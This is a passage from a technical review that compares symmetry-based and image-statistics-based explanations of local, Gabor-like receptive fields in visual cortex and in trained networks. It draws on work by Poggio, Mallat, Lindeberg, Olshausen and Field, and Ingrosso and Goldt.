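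Something else must therefore account for the stripes. Poggio and colleagues look for it in the way neurons store their templates. They consider it implausible that neurons record the individual frames of a moving scene, and propose that synapses change gradually under a Hebbian rule. The version they use is Oja's rule. If $v$ is a neuron's input, $w$ its weights and $u=w\cdot v$ its response, each input changes the weights by

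$$\Delta w=\gamma\,u\,(v-u\,w),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small learning rate. The first term strengthens synapses that are active when the neuron responds, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit. Averaged over many inputs with covariance matrix $C$, the two terms are $Cw$ and $(w^{\top}Cw)\,w$. The weights stop changing when these are equal, which makes $w$ an eigenvector of $C$ with length one. Only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is stable, so the neuron ends up computing the first principal component of its input. Inhibition between neighbouring neurons can drive some of them to the next few components instead.

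### The cortical equation

The principal components of shift-symmetric data are sinusoids. Poggio and colleagues avoid this outcome by giving each neuron a window. They assume that its synapses from the lateral geniculate nucleus lie densely at the centre of its field and thin out with distance, following a Gaussian function $g$. An image $t(x)$ therefore reaches the neuron as $g(x)\,t(x)$. In one dimension, the weights $\psi_n$ that the neuron can settle on satisfy

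$$\int g(x)\,g(\xi)\,R(\xi-x)\,\psi_n(\xi)\,d\xi=\nu_n\,\psi_n(x),$$

where $R$ is the autocorrelation of the images and $\nu_n$ an eigenvalue. Poggio and colleagues call this the cortical equation. If $g$ were constant, the left side would commute with shifts and sinusoids would solve the equation. The Gaussian breaks the shift symmetry, and the solutions fade out with the window.

The four-pixel ring shows the effect on a small scale. Take images with the covariance matrix $M$ used earlier, and a neuron with synapses of strength $\tfrac12$, $1$ and $\tfrac12$ on three neighbouring pixels and none on the fourth. Multiplying each covariance by the two synaptic strengths gives

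$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]\tfrac12&2&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Weights (left, centre, right) | Eigenvalue | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.28,\,1,\,0.28)$ | 2.28 | blob |
| $(1,\,0,\,-1)$ | 0.50 | edge |
| $(1,\,-0.56,\,1)$ | 0.22 | stripe with flanks of opposite sign |

The first three solutions of the continuous equation have the same shapes. Poggio and colleagues keep only these, because in their simulations the later solutions almost always have too little variance to distinguish from noise.

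The equation also links the width of a field to the wavelength of its stripes. Natural images have a power spectrum of roughly $1/\omega^2$, where $\omega$ is spatial frequency. In one dimension, we can write $\psi=g\,h$ and differentiate the equation twice, which gives

$$h''(x)=-k\,g(x)^2\,h(x)$$

for some constant $k$. The function $h$ bends back towards zero as a sinusoid does, but only where the window is open. Further out it is nearly straight. Multiplying it by the window leaves a few stripes that fade at the edges, much like a Gabor function. If the window is twice as wide, the same solution stretched by a factor of two satisfies the equation with $k/4$. The wavelength therefore grows in proportion to the window, and the fields of all sizes form a family of wavelets. This happens because a power-law spectrum has no preferred scale, so it is a consequence of a symmetry in the data.

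### Comparison with cats, monkeys and mice

For their simulations, Poggio and colleagues made short films by sliding patches of 40 natural images horizontally. They passed each frame through a simple model of the eye, which blurred it and then compared each point with its surroundings. They multiplied the result by a Gaussian window of one of 19 sizes, took a weighted difference between successive frames, and computed the principal components.

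Gabor-like fields appeared no matter which parts of the model eye they left out. When they plotted the fields by $n_x$ and $n_y$, the window's width and length in cycles of the wave, the simulated fields broadly agreed with data from cats, monkeys and mice. They put the values between 0.3 and 0.75 in all three species, with $n_y$ usually at least as large as $n_x$.

The match is looser than this range suggests. The macaque cells had a median distance of 0.43 from the origin, so nearly half must have at least one value below about 0.3. The theory can explain some of these cells, because its first solution is a blob without stripes. The mouse values come from Niell and Stryker's recordings. Since then, Fu and colleagues and others have found that many mouse neurons depart from the Gabor function, which weakens the case for one shape across the three species.

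Poggio and colleagues report that the data contradict one prediction at a statistically significant level. The edge solution has fewer cycles in its window than the stripe solution, so cells with an edge at the centre should have a smaller average $n_x$ than cells with a stripe. In macaques, however, the most sharply tuned cells tended to be those with an edge. Poggio and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic Hebbian rule would remove the disagreement.

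They also tested whether the order of the frames matters. Successive frames of a sliding patch differ by a small shift, so their difference approximates a derivative along the direction of motion. This amplifies fine detail in that direction and produces stripes perpendicular to it. If the frames come in random order, the orientation of the stripes should be random. When Poggio and colleagues scrambled the frames before taking the differences, the fields still looked like Gabor functions, but their width was no longer proportional to their wavelength. In this model, neurons can therefore acquire local stripes without continuous motion, but they need it for fields of different sizes to have the same shape.

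The goal of invariance plays a smaller part in this derivation than the paper's title suggests. Oja's rule finds the principal components of whatever the neuron receives, so the stripes follow from the statistics of the images and from the window. A system designed only to compress images through the same windows would learn the same weights. Invariance comes later, when complex cells pool the squared responses.

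The theory assumes the window, so it starts with local fields instead of deriving them. Poggio and colleagues suppose that genes set a range of window sizes before visual experience begins, and Anselmi and Poggio likewise assume that neither the size nor the position of the windows depends on experience. This is biologically reasonable, since a neuron's dendrites reach only so far. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that sparse coding and related methods produce Gabor-like fields without such a window. They prefer their own account because they see a clear evolutionary value in recognizing objects but not in sparsity.

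### The uncertainty argument

Anselmi and Poggio also give a reason for local templates that does come from invariance. A complex cell can pool only over a limited range of positions. If an object moves so far that some of the templates it activates lie outside this range, the pooled response changes. Templates that respond to the object at only a few positions let it move farther before this happens, so they give the largest range of invariance. The same reasoning applies to size, because magnifying an object lowers its spatial frequencies. A template should therefore respond to only a narrow band of frequencies.

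These two demands conflict. For any template, the spreads in position and in frequency satisfy

$$\Delta x\,\Delta\omega\ge\tfrac12,$$

where the spreads are the standard deviations of the template's energy over position and over frequency. Only functions of the form $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}e^{i\omega x}$, shifted or rescaled, reach the limit. These are the complex Gabor functions. Jones and Palmer had appealed to the same optimum as an efficient way to sample images, whereas Anselmi and Poggio present it as a condition for invariance to shifts and changes of size. They call it the only computational justification they know for the shape of simple cells.

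The argument doesn't determine the number of stripes, because every choice of $\sigma$ and $\omega$ reaches the limit, including $\omega=0$, which gives a plain blob. The argument also assumes that the product of the two spreads is the quantity to minimize. An animal that needs more tolerance to shifts than to changes of size would have no obvious reason to weigh the two spreads this way.

### Stability under small deformations

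Objects bend and tilt as well as move. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, therefore looks for a representation $\Phi$ that ignores shifts and changes only slightly when something deforms the image slightly. A deformation displaces the point $x$ by $\tau(x)$ and turns the image $f$ into $f_\tau(x)=f(x-\tau(x))$. Mallat requires

$$\|\Phi(f)-\Phi(f_\tau)\|\le C\,\|f\|\,\bigl(\sup|\nabla\tau|+\sup|H\tau|\bigr)$$

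with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the deformation. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures how strongly the deformation stretches the image at each point, and the second derivatives $H\tau$ measure how the stretching varies from place to place. Both are zero for a uniform shift, so the condition includes invariance to shifts.

The magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients are invariant to shifts but fail this test. Stretching an image by about 1% turns $f(x)$ into $f(0.99x)$, so a wave with 100 cycles across the image then has 99. These two waves are orthogonal over the width of the image, so all the energy moves from one Fourier coefficient to another, and the power spectrum changes as much as it would for a different pattern. A wave with 2 cycles becomes one with 1.98, and its correlation with the original stays above 0.99. Mallat shows that the change grows in proportion to frequency,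 so no single constant $C$ works for all images.

Other shift-invariant summaries are unstable in the same way. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) shows this for the autocorrelation, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) shows it for moving every image to a standard position. The bispectrum multiplies the same Fourier coefficients, so it should be unstable too.

Mallat's remedy is to use filters whose bandwidth increases with their preferred frequency. Suppose a filter has a preferred frequency of 100 cycles per image and its response falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 cycles. It responds to 99 cycles at 99.9% of its full strength, so the stretch hardly affects it. A filter with such a broad band has to be narrow in space, and this one's window has a standard deviation of 0.8% of the image width, or 0.8 cycles of its wave. If the bandwidth is always 20%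 of the preferred frequency, every filter's window has a standard deviation of 0.8 cycles, and the filters are wavelets. A cortical cell with $n_x=0.5$ has a bandwidth of about 32%, which would make it even less sensitive to stretches.

When an image moves, its wavelet responses move with it. Averaging them over all positions would give a useless invariant, because the positive and negative responses cancel. Mallat therefore takes the absolute value of a complex wavelet's response before averaging. This absolute value varies more slowly across the image than the original response, and it is the square root of the energy model's output for a complex cell.

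The averaging discards information about how the absolute values vary from place to place. To recover it, Mallat applies a second set of wavelets to the absolute values, takes absolute values again, and repeats the process. For example, if two waves of similar frequency activate the same wavelet, its absolute response rises and falls at the difference between their frequencies. A wavelet in the next layer can detect this beat. Mallat calls the cascade a scattering transform and proves that it meets the stability condition. It can also distinguish random textures with the same power spectrum.

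This argument gives the best reason for localization so far. It doesn't need to assume a window set by anatomy, because the local filters follow from a requirement that any system for recognizing real objects would plausibly face. The requirement is that a small deformation should change the representation only a little, though a large one may change it a lot. This differs from invariance to a group, and it fits complex cells better than exact invariance does.

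But Mallat proves only that wavelets are sufficient for stability, so other local filters could also work. The proof requires smooth, localized functions, but their window need not be Gaussian. Mallat's numerical examples use a wavelet built from cubic splines, and the filters are chosen in advance rather than learned. One could test whether stability leads to local filters in practice by training the bispectral networks of Sanborn and colleagues on small stretches as well as shifts.

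### Gaussian derivatives from the geometry of viewing

Tony Lindeberg's theory also starts from how images of an object change, but it requires equivariance, which Lindeberg calls covariance. In *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, Lindeberg (2025) argues that equivariant responses carry more information than invariant ones. If the cortex has receptive fields of many shapes, it can match one field's response to one view with another field's response to a second view. Later stages can then build invariance by selecting among the fields.

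The profile of these fields follows from conditions on how a visual system should smooth an image. Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, lists four main ones:

- The smoothing is linear.
- It treats all positions alike.
- The step from a finer to a coarser scale always has the same form, so smoothing twice amounts to smoothing once by a larger amount.
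- Smoothing creates no new structure, which means that the value at a local maximum never rises and the value at a local minimum never falls.

With some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that the smoothed image $L$ changes with the scale $s$ according to a diffusion equation, like heat spreading through a metal plate:

$$\partial_sL=\tfrac12\,\nabla^{\top}(\Sigma\,\nabla L).$$

The solution blurs the image with a Gaussian. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the amount of blur in each direction, so the Gaussian can be round or elongated. The field is local because it blurs the image by a finite amount.

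So far the theory yields blobs. Lindeberg obtains models of simple cells by adding derivatives:

$$T(x)=\sigma_\varphi^m\,\partial_\varphi^m\,g(x;\Sigma),$$

where $g$ is the Gaussian, $\varphi$ the direction of the derivative, $\sigma_\varphi$ the width of the Gaussian in that direction and $m$ the order. The first derivative has a bright region next to a dark one, and the second has a central stripe with two flanks. These derivatives do not respond to uniform light, which makes them sensible detectors of change. But the four conditions do not call for them, and they do not determine $m$, which sets the number of stripes.

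The geometry of viewing enters through the variety of the fields. If a small patch of surface undergoes the linear transformation $A$ between two views, a field with matrix $\Sigma$ in the first view corresponds to one with

$$\Sigma'=A\,\Sigma\,A^{\top}$$

in the second. For example, turning a flat surface by 60 degrees about a vertical axis halves its apparent width. A round field with variances $(4,4)$ then corresponds to one with variances $(1,4)$, which is twice as tall as it is wide. A visual system that compares the two views needs both fields.

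Lindeberg considers changes in distance, viewing direction, motion and the speed of events, and derives from them seven ways in which simple cells should vary. Four are spatial: size, orientation, elongation, and the angle between the preferred direction and the long axis of the window. The other three are the direction of the preferred motion, its speed, and the duration of the response. The evidence for variation in the angle is mixed, since tilted windows fit mouse neurons but few macaque cells. A lack of variety in size would not refute the theory, because Lindeberg allows that the primary visual cortex may represent only the finest scales, with coarser ones represented in later areas.

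Equivariance does not favour Gaussian derivatives over Gabor functions. Applying a linear transformation to a Gabor function gives another Gabor function, possibly with a tilted window, so a complete family of them could match the two views equally well. Only the conditions on smoothing favour Gaussian derivatives. The two advantages Lindeberg names over Gabor models are the derivation from axioms and a more explicit theory of how the fields transform, not a closer fit to neurons.

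The data do not clearly favour either Gaussian derivatives or Gabor functions. The first derivative of a Gaussian is a limiting case of the Gabor function, so a Gabor function with an adjustable wavelength can fit an edge-type field at least as well, though it needs an extra parameter. The two differ more for fields with a central stripe. In a Gaussian derivative, excitation and inhibition cancel exactly under uniform light, as Hubel and Wiesel's definition of a simple cell requires. In a Gabor function with a stripe at its centre, they do not cancel completely, and the remaining response is a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2n_x^2}$ of the response of the window alone. This fraction is 17% for $n_x=0.3$ and 0.7% for $n_x=0.5$. Gaussian derivatives therefore have an advantage for cells with few stripes, but they need a high order $m$ for cells with many stripes, while a Gabor function only needs a shorter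 wavelength.

Orientation tuning does not show whether Gaussian derivatives or Gabor functions describe cells better. When a first-derivative field with a round window is shown stripes of its preferred width, its response falls to half once the stripes turn 60 degrees from its preferred orientation. The angle is 35 degrees if the window is twice as long as it is wide, and 23 degrees if it is three times as long. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models* (2023) finds that elongation narrows the tuning of Gabor functions too. The wide range of tuning that laboratories have measured is thus evidence that cells vary in elongation, whichever formula describes them.

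Lindeberg's 2026 paper adds that the receptive fields of mouse neurons, reconstructed from calcium imaging, vary in elongation as the theory predicts. The agreement is encouraging, but fields that arise from a random sample of ON and OFF inputs should also differ in elongation. A more specific test would compare how often each degree of elongation occurs with how often animals see surfaces at the corresponding slants. Lindeberg describes the support for the predictions as partial and proposes new recordings to test them.

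### Slow feature analysis

If the need for invariance shapes the filters, changing the transformations should change the filters. Researchers have tried this with slow feature analysis, which learns functions of the input whose output $y$ varies as slowly as possible over time. It minimizes the average of $\dot y^2$, the squared rate of change, while requiring each output to have zero mean and unit variance and to be uncorrelated with the others. These requirements exclude constant outputs. When an object moves, the brightness at each point changes quickly but the object stays the same, so a slow output is likely to be invariant to the movement.

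Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, moved, rotated and zoomed a small window over 36 photographs to produce 250,000 frames of 16 by 16 pixels. They found the quadratic functions of two successive frames whose output changed most slowly. Most of the resulting units behaved like complex cells. They responded most strongly to striped patterns that looked like Gabor functions, and their responses hardly depended on the phase of the stripes. Some units responded more to one direction of motion, and ten of 100 responded at least 20% less when the stripes extended beyond a certain length, as some cortical neurons do.

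The control experiments are more informative about symmetry. Berkes and Wiskott kept the photographs and varied the transformations. Gabor-like stimuli appeared in every simulation where the window moved across the image, and in none of the others. With rotation alone, the best stimuli were circular patterns, and with zoom alone, they had small spots at the centre. They note that neither pattern occurs in the primary visual cortex. Berkes and Wiskott then kept the transformations, replaced the photographs with random noise that had a similar power spectrum but no objects or edges, and got almost the same results.

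In this model, the transformations matter far more than the content of the images. The causal claim needs this kind of evidence, although this evidence comes from a learning method with a chosen objective and not from an animal.

Sprekeler and Wiskott (2011), in *A Theory of Slow Feature Analysis for Transformation-Based Input Signals*, explain the result with group theory. They assume that the input's statistics do not change under the transformations. The slowest functions are then the eigenfunctions of an operator that depends only on the transformations and their average squared speeds, not on the images. The result needs both kinds of symmetry, because the objective rewards outputs that change little under the transformations and the proof assumes that the data's statistics are symmetric.

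Sprekeler and Wiskott also suggest that this kind of learning could begin before the eyes open, with retinal waves, because these move like natural scenes. A rule that favours slow outputs can work even when the input contains no objects. It would train neurons to respond steadily while a wave passes, and so push the developing cortex towards tolerance of shifts.

But slow feature analysis does not explain why the fields are local. Sprekeler and Wiskott show that full invariance to shifts again leads to the energy model with sinusoids in place of Gabor functions, so the best stimuli fill the entire image. They acknowledge that this disagrees with recordings from the cortex. Averaging over a larger area makes the output slower, so the method always favours the largest area available. In the simulations, the best stimuli faded towards the edges of the 16-pixel patch because new parts of the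 photograph kept entering there. Sprekeler and Wiskott conclude that the fields were as spread out as this constraint allowed. The patch therefore made the fields local, as the Gaussian window did for Poggio and colleagues.

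## Local filters from the statistics of images

The main alternative to the symmetry account explains local, striped filters without assuming a window. It attributes them to the edges that fill photographs and to a learning method that represents each photograph with as few features as possible. This method does not reward ignoring shifts in the image.

### Why principal components are extended waves

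In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) computed the principal components of 8 by 8 pixel patches of natural scenes. Each component filled the whole patch, as one would expect if the statistics are roughly the same at every position. A few looked oriented, but only because they combined a small number of low-frequency waves. When Olshausen and Field scrambled the phases of the images' Fourier coefficients, which destroys the edges, the components looked identical to the originals.

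Principal components depend only on the covariance, which for shift-symmetric images contains the same information as the average power spectrum. But an edge depends on phase, because a step from dark to bright is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at the step. Shifting these waves relative to one another removes the step without changing their power. Olshausen and Field illustrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. When they synthesized a new image that matched its statistics for all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, the lines disappeared. The lines reappeared when they instead matched the statistics of blocks of 3 by 3 pixels.

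The same thing happens with the light sources between the pixels of the four-pixel ring. Suppose that each image has exactly one randomly chosen source on, with a brightness of $2$ or $-2$ relative to the mean. Typical images are $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(0,-2,-2,0)$. Each source still has variance 1 and no two are correlated, so the covariance matrix is still $M$. The principal components are therefore still waves, even though every image is now a multiple of one source's local pattern.

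### Sparse coding

Sparse coding finds such patterns. The best-known version comes from a 1996 letter to *Nature* by Olshausen and Field, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. It describes an image $I$ as a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$ with coefficients $a_i$ and minimizes

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Bigl[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

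where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second charges for active coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Olshausen and Field tried $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$ for $S(u)$, with similar results. All three make one large coefficient cheaper than several moderate ones with the same total power.

Suppose an image is $(2,2,0,0)$, features have length one, and the penalty is the sum of absolute coefficients. The local pattern $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ reproduces the image with one coefficient, $2\sqrt2$, for a penalty of 2.83. Fourier waves need at least two coefficients of 2, one for $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and one for $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, giving a penalty of 4. Both descriptions are exact and have the same total power, so the local pattern gives a lower objective only because of the second term.

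For each image, the learning algorithm finds the coefficients that minimize $E$, then adds to each feature a small multiple of the remaining error, weighted by that feature's coefficient. This update is a Hebbian rule applied to the error.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 features on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Apart from some low-frequency features, nearly all became local, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide.

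They also ran the algorithm on artificial images made of a few active components. It learned single pixels when the components were single pixels, gratings when they were gratings that filled the image, and Gabor functions when they were overlapping Gabor functions. Sparseness therefore favours whatever components the images are made of, rather than local features in general. In photographs, these components are local and oriented.

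### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The light sources in the last ring example are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is on, the other three must be off.

Many sets of filters produce uncorrelated outputs. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the images and has an inverse, every matrix of the form

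$$W=R\,C^{-1/2}$$

with $R$ orthogonal gives uncorrelated outputs of variance 1. One choice of $R$ gives the rescaled principal components. Setting $R=I$ gives zero-phase whitening filters, which are shifted copies of a single shape if $C$ commutes with shifts. For Gaussian images, uncorrelated outputs are also independent, so every $R$ does equally well. If the images are mixtures of independent non-Gaussian components, only the right $R$ separates them.

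Bell and Sejnowski (1996) applied ICA to natural scenes and compared the result with principal components and zero-phase whitening. Some of the ICA filters were Gabor-like, and their outputs had higher kurtosis. An output has high kurtosis if it is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a variable with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian variable, and excess kurtosis is the amount above 3. *The independent components of natural scenes are edge filters*, by Bell, Sejnowski and Bartlett, also reports that ICA yields localized filters.

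Bell and Sejnowski offered this as an answer to the physiologist Horace Barlow, who had asked why we have edge detectors. The filters' likeness to simple cells is better established than the benefit to the animal that is supposed to explain it. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that some studies found the higher-order correlations in natural images to be insignificant, while others reported more than 100% extra gain for ICA over methods based on pairwise correlations.

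### Mismatches with cortical fields

Hunter and Hibbard (2016) point out in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* that the ICA filters in Ringach's comparison responded to a narrower range of frequencies and orientations than the macaque's simple cells did.

The models also produce too few round fields. Early experiments did little to reveal this problem, because researchers who use oriented bars or gratings to find neurons easily miss those with round fields. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared models with recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice, and found that standard sparse coding produced a much smaller share of round fields than the animals had.

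They suspected that the problem was how sparse coding combines features. It adds them up, as if objects were transparent, whereas a branch in a real scene hides what is behind it. In their alternative, each pixel takes the value of whichever active feature is strongest there. In every control they ran, this model produced far more round fields than an otherwise identical additive model, and it could match the proportions of round fields found in the animals.

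The improvement does not prove that the cortex is adapted to occlusion. Bornschein and colleagues mention two additive models that also produce many round fields at particular levels of sparseness or with particular numbers of features. They also found that the shapes depend on how the images are filtered beforehand. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, by Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), adds a penalty on similar features to restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn the probability distribution of their inputs. When trained on photographs without this penalty, these networks can learn many features that are spread out or repeated. The penalty made the learned fields look much like those of macaque simple cells.

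The most biologically detailed of these models comes from *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025). It simulates 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory cortical neurons that communicate by spikes. Their input comes from 512 simulated geniculate cells, half ON and half OFF, which respond to patches of photographs. Each synapse changes according to the timing of the spikes on either side of it, and each neuron adjusts its firing threshold to keep its average rate near a target, which is 2 spikes per second for the excitatory neurons. The model does not minimize an explicit sparse coding objective.

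Gabor functions fitted the receptive fields of 369 of the 400 excitatory neurons with an error below 10%. Some of the 369 may not have detected stripes, because the network also contained round fields. On a plot of $n_x$ and $n_y$, the fields lay in the same region as those of cats and macaques but did not cover the animals' full range. The low target rate probably helped make the activity sparse. Even so, the model shows that local learning rules can produce these fields without a global objective.

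### Why different learners find the same features

If photographs are sparse sums of certain features, any learner that finds a sufficiently sparse description should find those features. This would explain universality without reference to a group. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a theorem of this kind. Hillar later co-authored *Harmonics of Learning*, which gives the explanation based on groups.

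Suppose every data vector is $y=Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the $m$ features and the code $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Suppose also that no two such codes give the same $y$, which is called the spark condition. Then, given enough varied data, any set of $m$ features that reproduces all the data with at most $k$ active at a time must match the columns of $A$, apart from their order and scale.

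The ring with one active light source is the simplest case, with $m=4$ and $k=1$. Four images, one from each source, are enough to determine the features up to scale and order, because any four features that reproduce each image with a single feature must be multiples of $(1,1,0,0)$ and its three shifts. With two active sources, the spark condition fails because the uniform image $(1,1,1,1)$ is the sum of $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ and also of $(0,1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$.

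Guaranteeing uniqueness can take an enormous amount of data. For randomly drawn codes, Hillar and Sommer need $k+1$ examples for every possible choice of $k$ features from $m$, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in total. With 192 features, this is 55,008 examples for $k=2$ and more than $10^{17}$ for $k=10$. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data need not contain every combination of features, and extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the recovered features grows at most in proportion to the noise. In simulations of small cases, far fewer examples than the guarantee requires were usually enough.

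Garfinkle and Hillar wanted to explain why different algorithms find Gabor-like features in different sets of photographs. Their theorem is an important step, but it assumes that the data are sparse sums, and occlusion breaks that assumption in real scenes. It also applies only when the learners being compared use the same kind of description. The additive and occlusive models of Bornschein and colleagues learned different proportions of round fields from the same photographs.

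Uniqueness of the features doesn't guarantee that two systems have similar weights, either. In an example from Hillar and Sommer, a random matrix compresses image patches to half their size, and sparse coding then learns features from the compressed patches. These features look like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovers Gabor functions. The units therefore respond to the same patterns as units trained on uncompressed patches.

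### The Gaussian control

Sparse coding and ICA reward sparse or independent outputs. Image classifiers learn local filters even though their objectives usually don't include such a reward. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked which property of the images is responsible.

A network with 100 hidden units was trained to distinguish two classes of synthetic images. Each hidden unit was connected to all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, so nothing in the architecture made the filters local. Pixels were correlated over distances of about 3 pixels in one class and about 6 in the other. Within each class, the statistics were the same at every position.

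To make an image, they drew a smooth Gaussian pattern $z$ and passed every pixel through a saturating function:

$$x_i=\frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)},$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. If the gain $g$ is small, the function is nearly linear, and the image stays Gaussian and blurry. If $g$ is large, most pixels end up close to one of two values, with sharp edges between bright and dark regions.

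The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units developed local receptive fields, spread over the image, and responded to the class with the longer correlations. The weights of the other half were combinations of a few high-frequency Fourier waves.

For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance, computed after the saturating step. The network did slightly worse on these images, and all of its units learned combinations of Fourier waves instead of becoming local.

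They measured localization with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\bigl(\sum_i w_i^2\bigr)^2}.$$

If $m$ weights have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, the ratio is $m/m^2=1/m$. On the four-pixel ring, $(1,0,0,0)$ scores 1, $(1,1,0,0)$ scores $\tfrac12$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ scores $\tfrac14$. In a 28 by 28 image, a filter with equal weights on 20 pixels scores 0.05, while a typical sinusoid scores about $1.5/784$, or 0.002. The ratio does not depend on where the large weights are, so $(1,0,-1,0)$ also scores $\tfrac12$. Checking that the large weights lie next to each other therefore requires looking at the filters.

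The two data sets in this control have the same shift symmetry and the same covariance. In both, shifting an image does not change its class, so the task is also shift-invariant. Neither the symmetry of the data nor pressure on the network to become invariant can therefore explain why one network learned local filters and the other did not. The difference must come from the higher-order statistics.

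A simplified model with a single neuron shows how. For Gaussian images, its weights change on average according to

$$\dot w=\tfrac12\,(\alpha_1C_1+\alpha_2C_2)\,w,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ depend on the weights only through the variance of the neuron's input in each class. Both matrices commute with shifts, so both have sinusoids as eigenvectors, and each wave in $w$ grows or shrinks at its own rate. When learning stops, the wave of frequency $k$ must either be absent or satisfy

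$$\alpha_1\lambda_k^{(1)}+\alpha_2\lambda_k^{(2)}=0,$$

where $\lambda_k^{(1)}$ and $\lambda_k^{(2)}$ are its eigenvalues in the two classes. This fixes the ratio of the eigenvalues. Since the ratio generally differs from one frequency to the next, only a few waves can survive, and a few waves cannot add up to a small patch.

For non-Gaussian images, the equation has an extra term containing the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the average product of four pixels that pairwise correlations do not account for. This term lets waves of different frequencies affect each other's growth. With the term included, the neuron became more local as Ingrosso and Goldt increased the gain. When they deleted it, the neuron did not become local at any gain.

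### Which pixel distributions produce local weights

Images can depart from a Gaussian distribution in many ways, and not all of them produce local filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed a single ReLU neuron that should output 1 for the class with longer correlations and 0 for the other. They assumed shift-symmetric images, nearly independent distant pixels, and equal probability for each image and its negative. Early in training, the weights of a neuron with many inputs then follow

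$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\dot w=F(a)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,\qquad a=\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}},$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. If each pixel has variance 1, $a_i$ is the correlation between pixel $i$ and the neuron's total input in the class with longer correlations. The function $F$, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, acts on each entry separately and converts this correlation into growth of the pixel's weight. The second term mainly keeps the weights from growing too large.

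The shape of $F$ depends on the marginal distribution, the distribution of values at a single pixel. For variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, expanding $F$ to third order gives

$$F(a)\approx\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\Bigl(a-\frac{\kappa}{6}\,a^3\Bigr).$$

For Gaussian pixels $\kappa=0$, and $F$ is exactly linear. For pixels that are always $1$ or $-1$, $\kappa=-2$, the lowest possible value. A pixel with a correlation of 0.3 then gets a push only 3% stronger than in the Gaussian case, but at a correlation of 0.9 the push is 34% stronger. Weights in a region where they are already slightly larger therefore grow faster than the rest, and a local bump forms. If $\kappa$ is positive, strongly correlated pixels get a weaker push and such bumps flatten out.

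Lufkin and colleagues varied the excess kurtosis in two families of images and trained the neuron from 30 random starting points at each setting. The inverse participation ratio came close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and stayed near zero when it was positive. The starting weights made almost no difference. The equation strictly holds only until the weights become local, but in 26 of 28 runs with two-valued pixels it predicted exactly where the bump would form. The rule also held for networks with ten hidden units, though some units stayed wavelike when the output weights could change as well.

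Even infinite kurtosis does not produce local filters here. Lufkin and colleagues showed this with elliptical distributions, which include Gaussian images multiplied by a random overall contrast. For these images, every weighted sum of the pixels has the same distribution shape, and the weights change only its spread. The neuron's average error therefore depends on the weights only through $w^\top\Sigma_0w$ and $w^\top\Sigma_1w$. Its gradient is a combination of $\Sigma_0w$ and $\Sigma_1w$, as in the Gaussian case, so the weights again settle on a sinusoid. In one test, the total input had infinite kurtosis, and the learned weights differed from a sinusoid by about 10% of their length. The images were far from Gaussian because of their contrast, not because of local structure.

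ICA learned local filters from images whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, although the single-neuron analysis predicts that a network trained on the same images would learn waves. ICA seeks outputs that are as non-Gaussian as possible, whether their excess kurtosis is positive or negative. Higher-order statistics matter for both methods, but those that produce local filters in one need not do so in the other.

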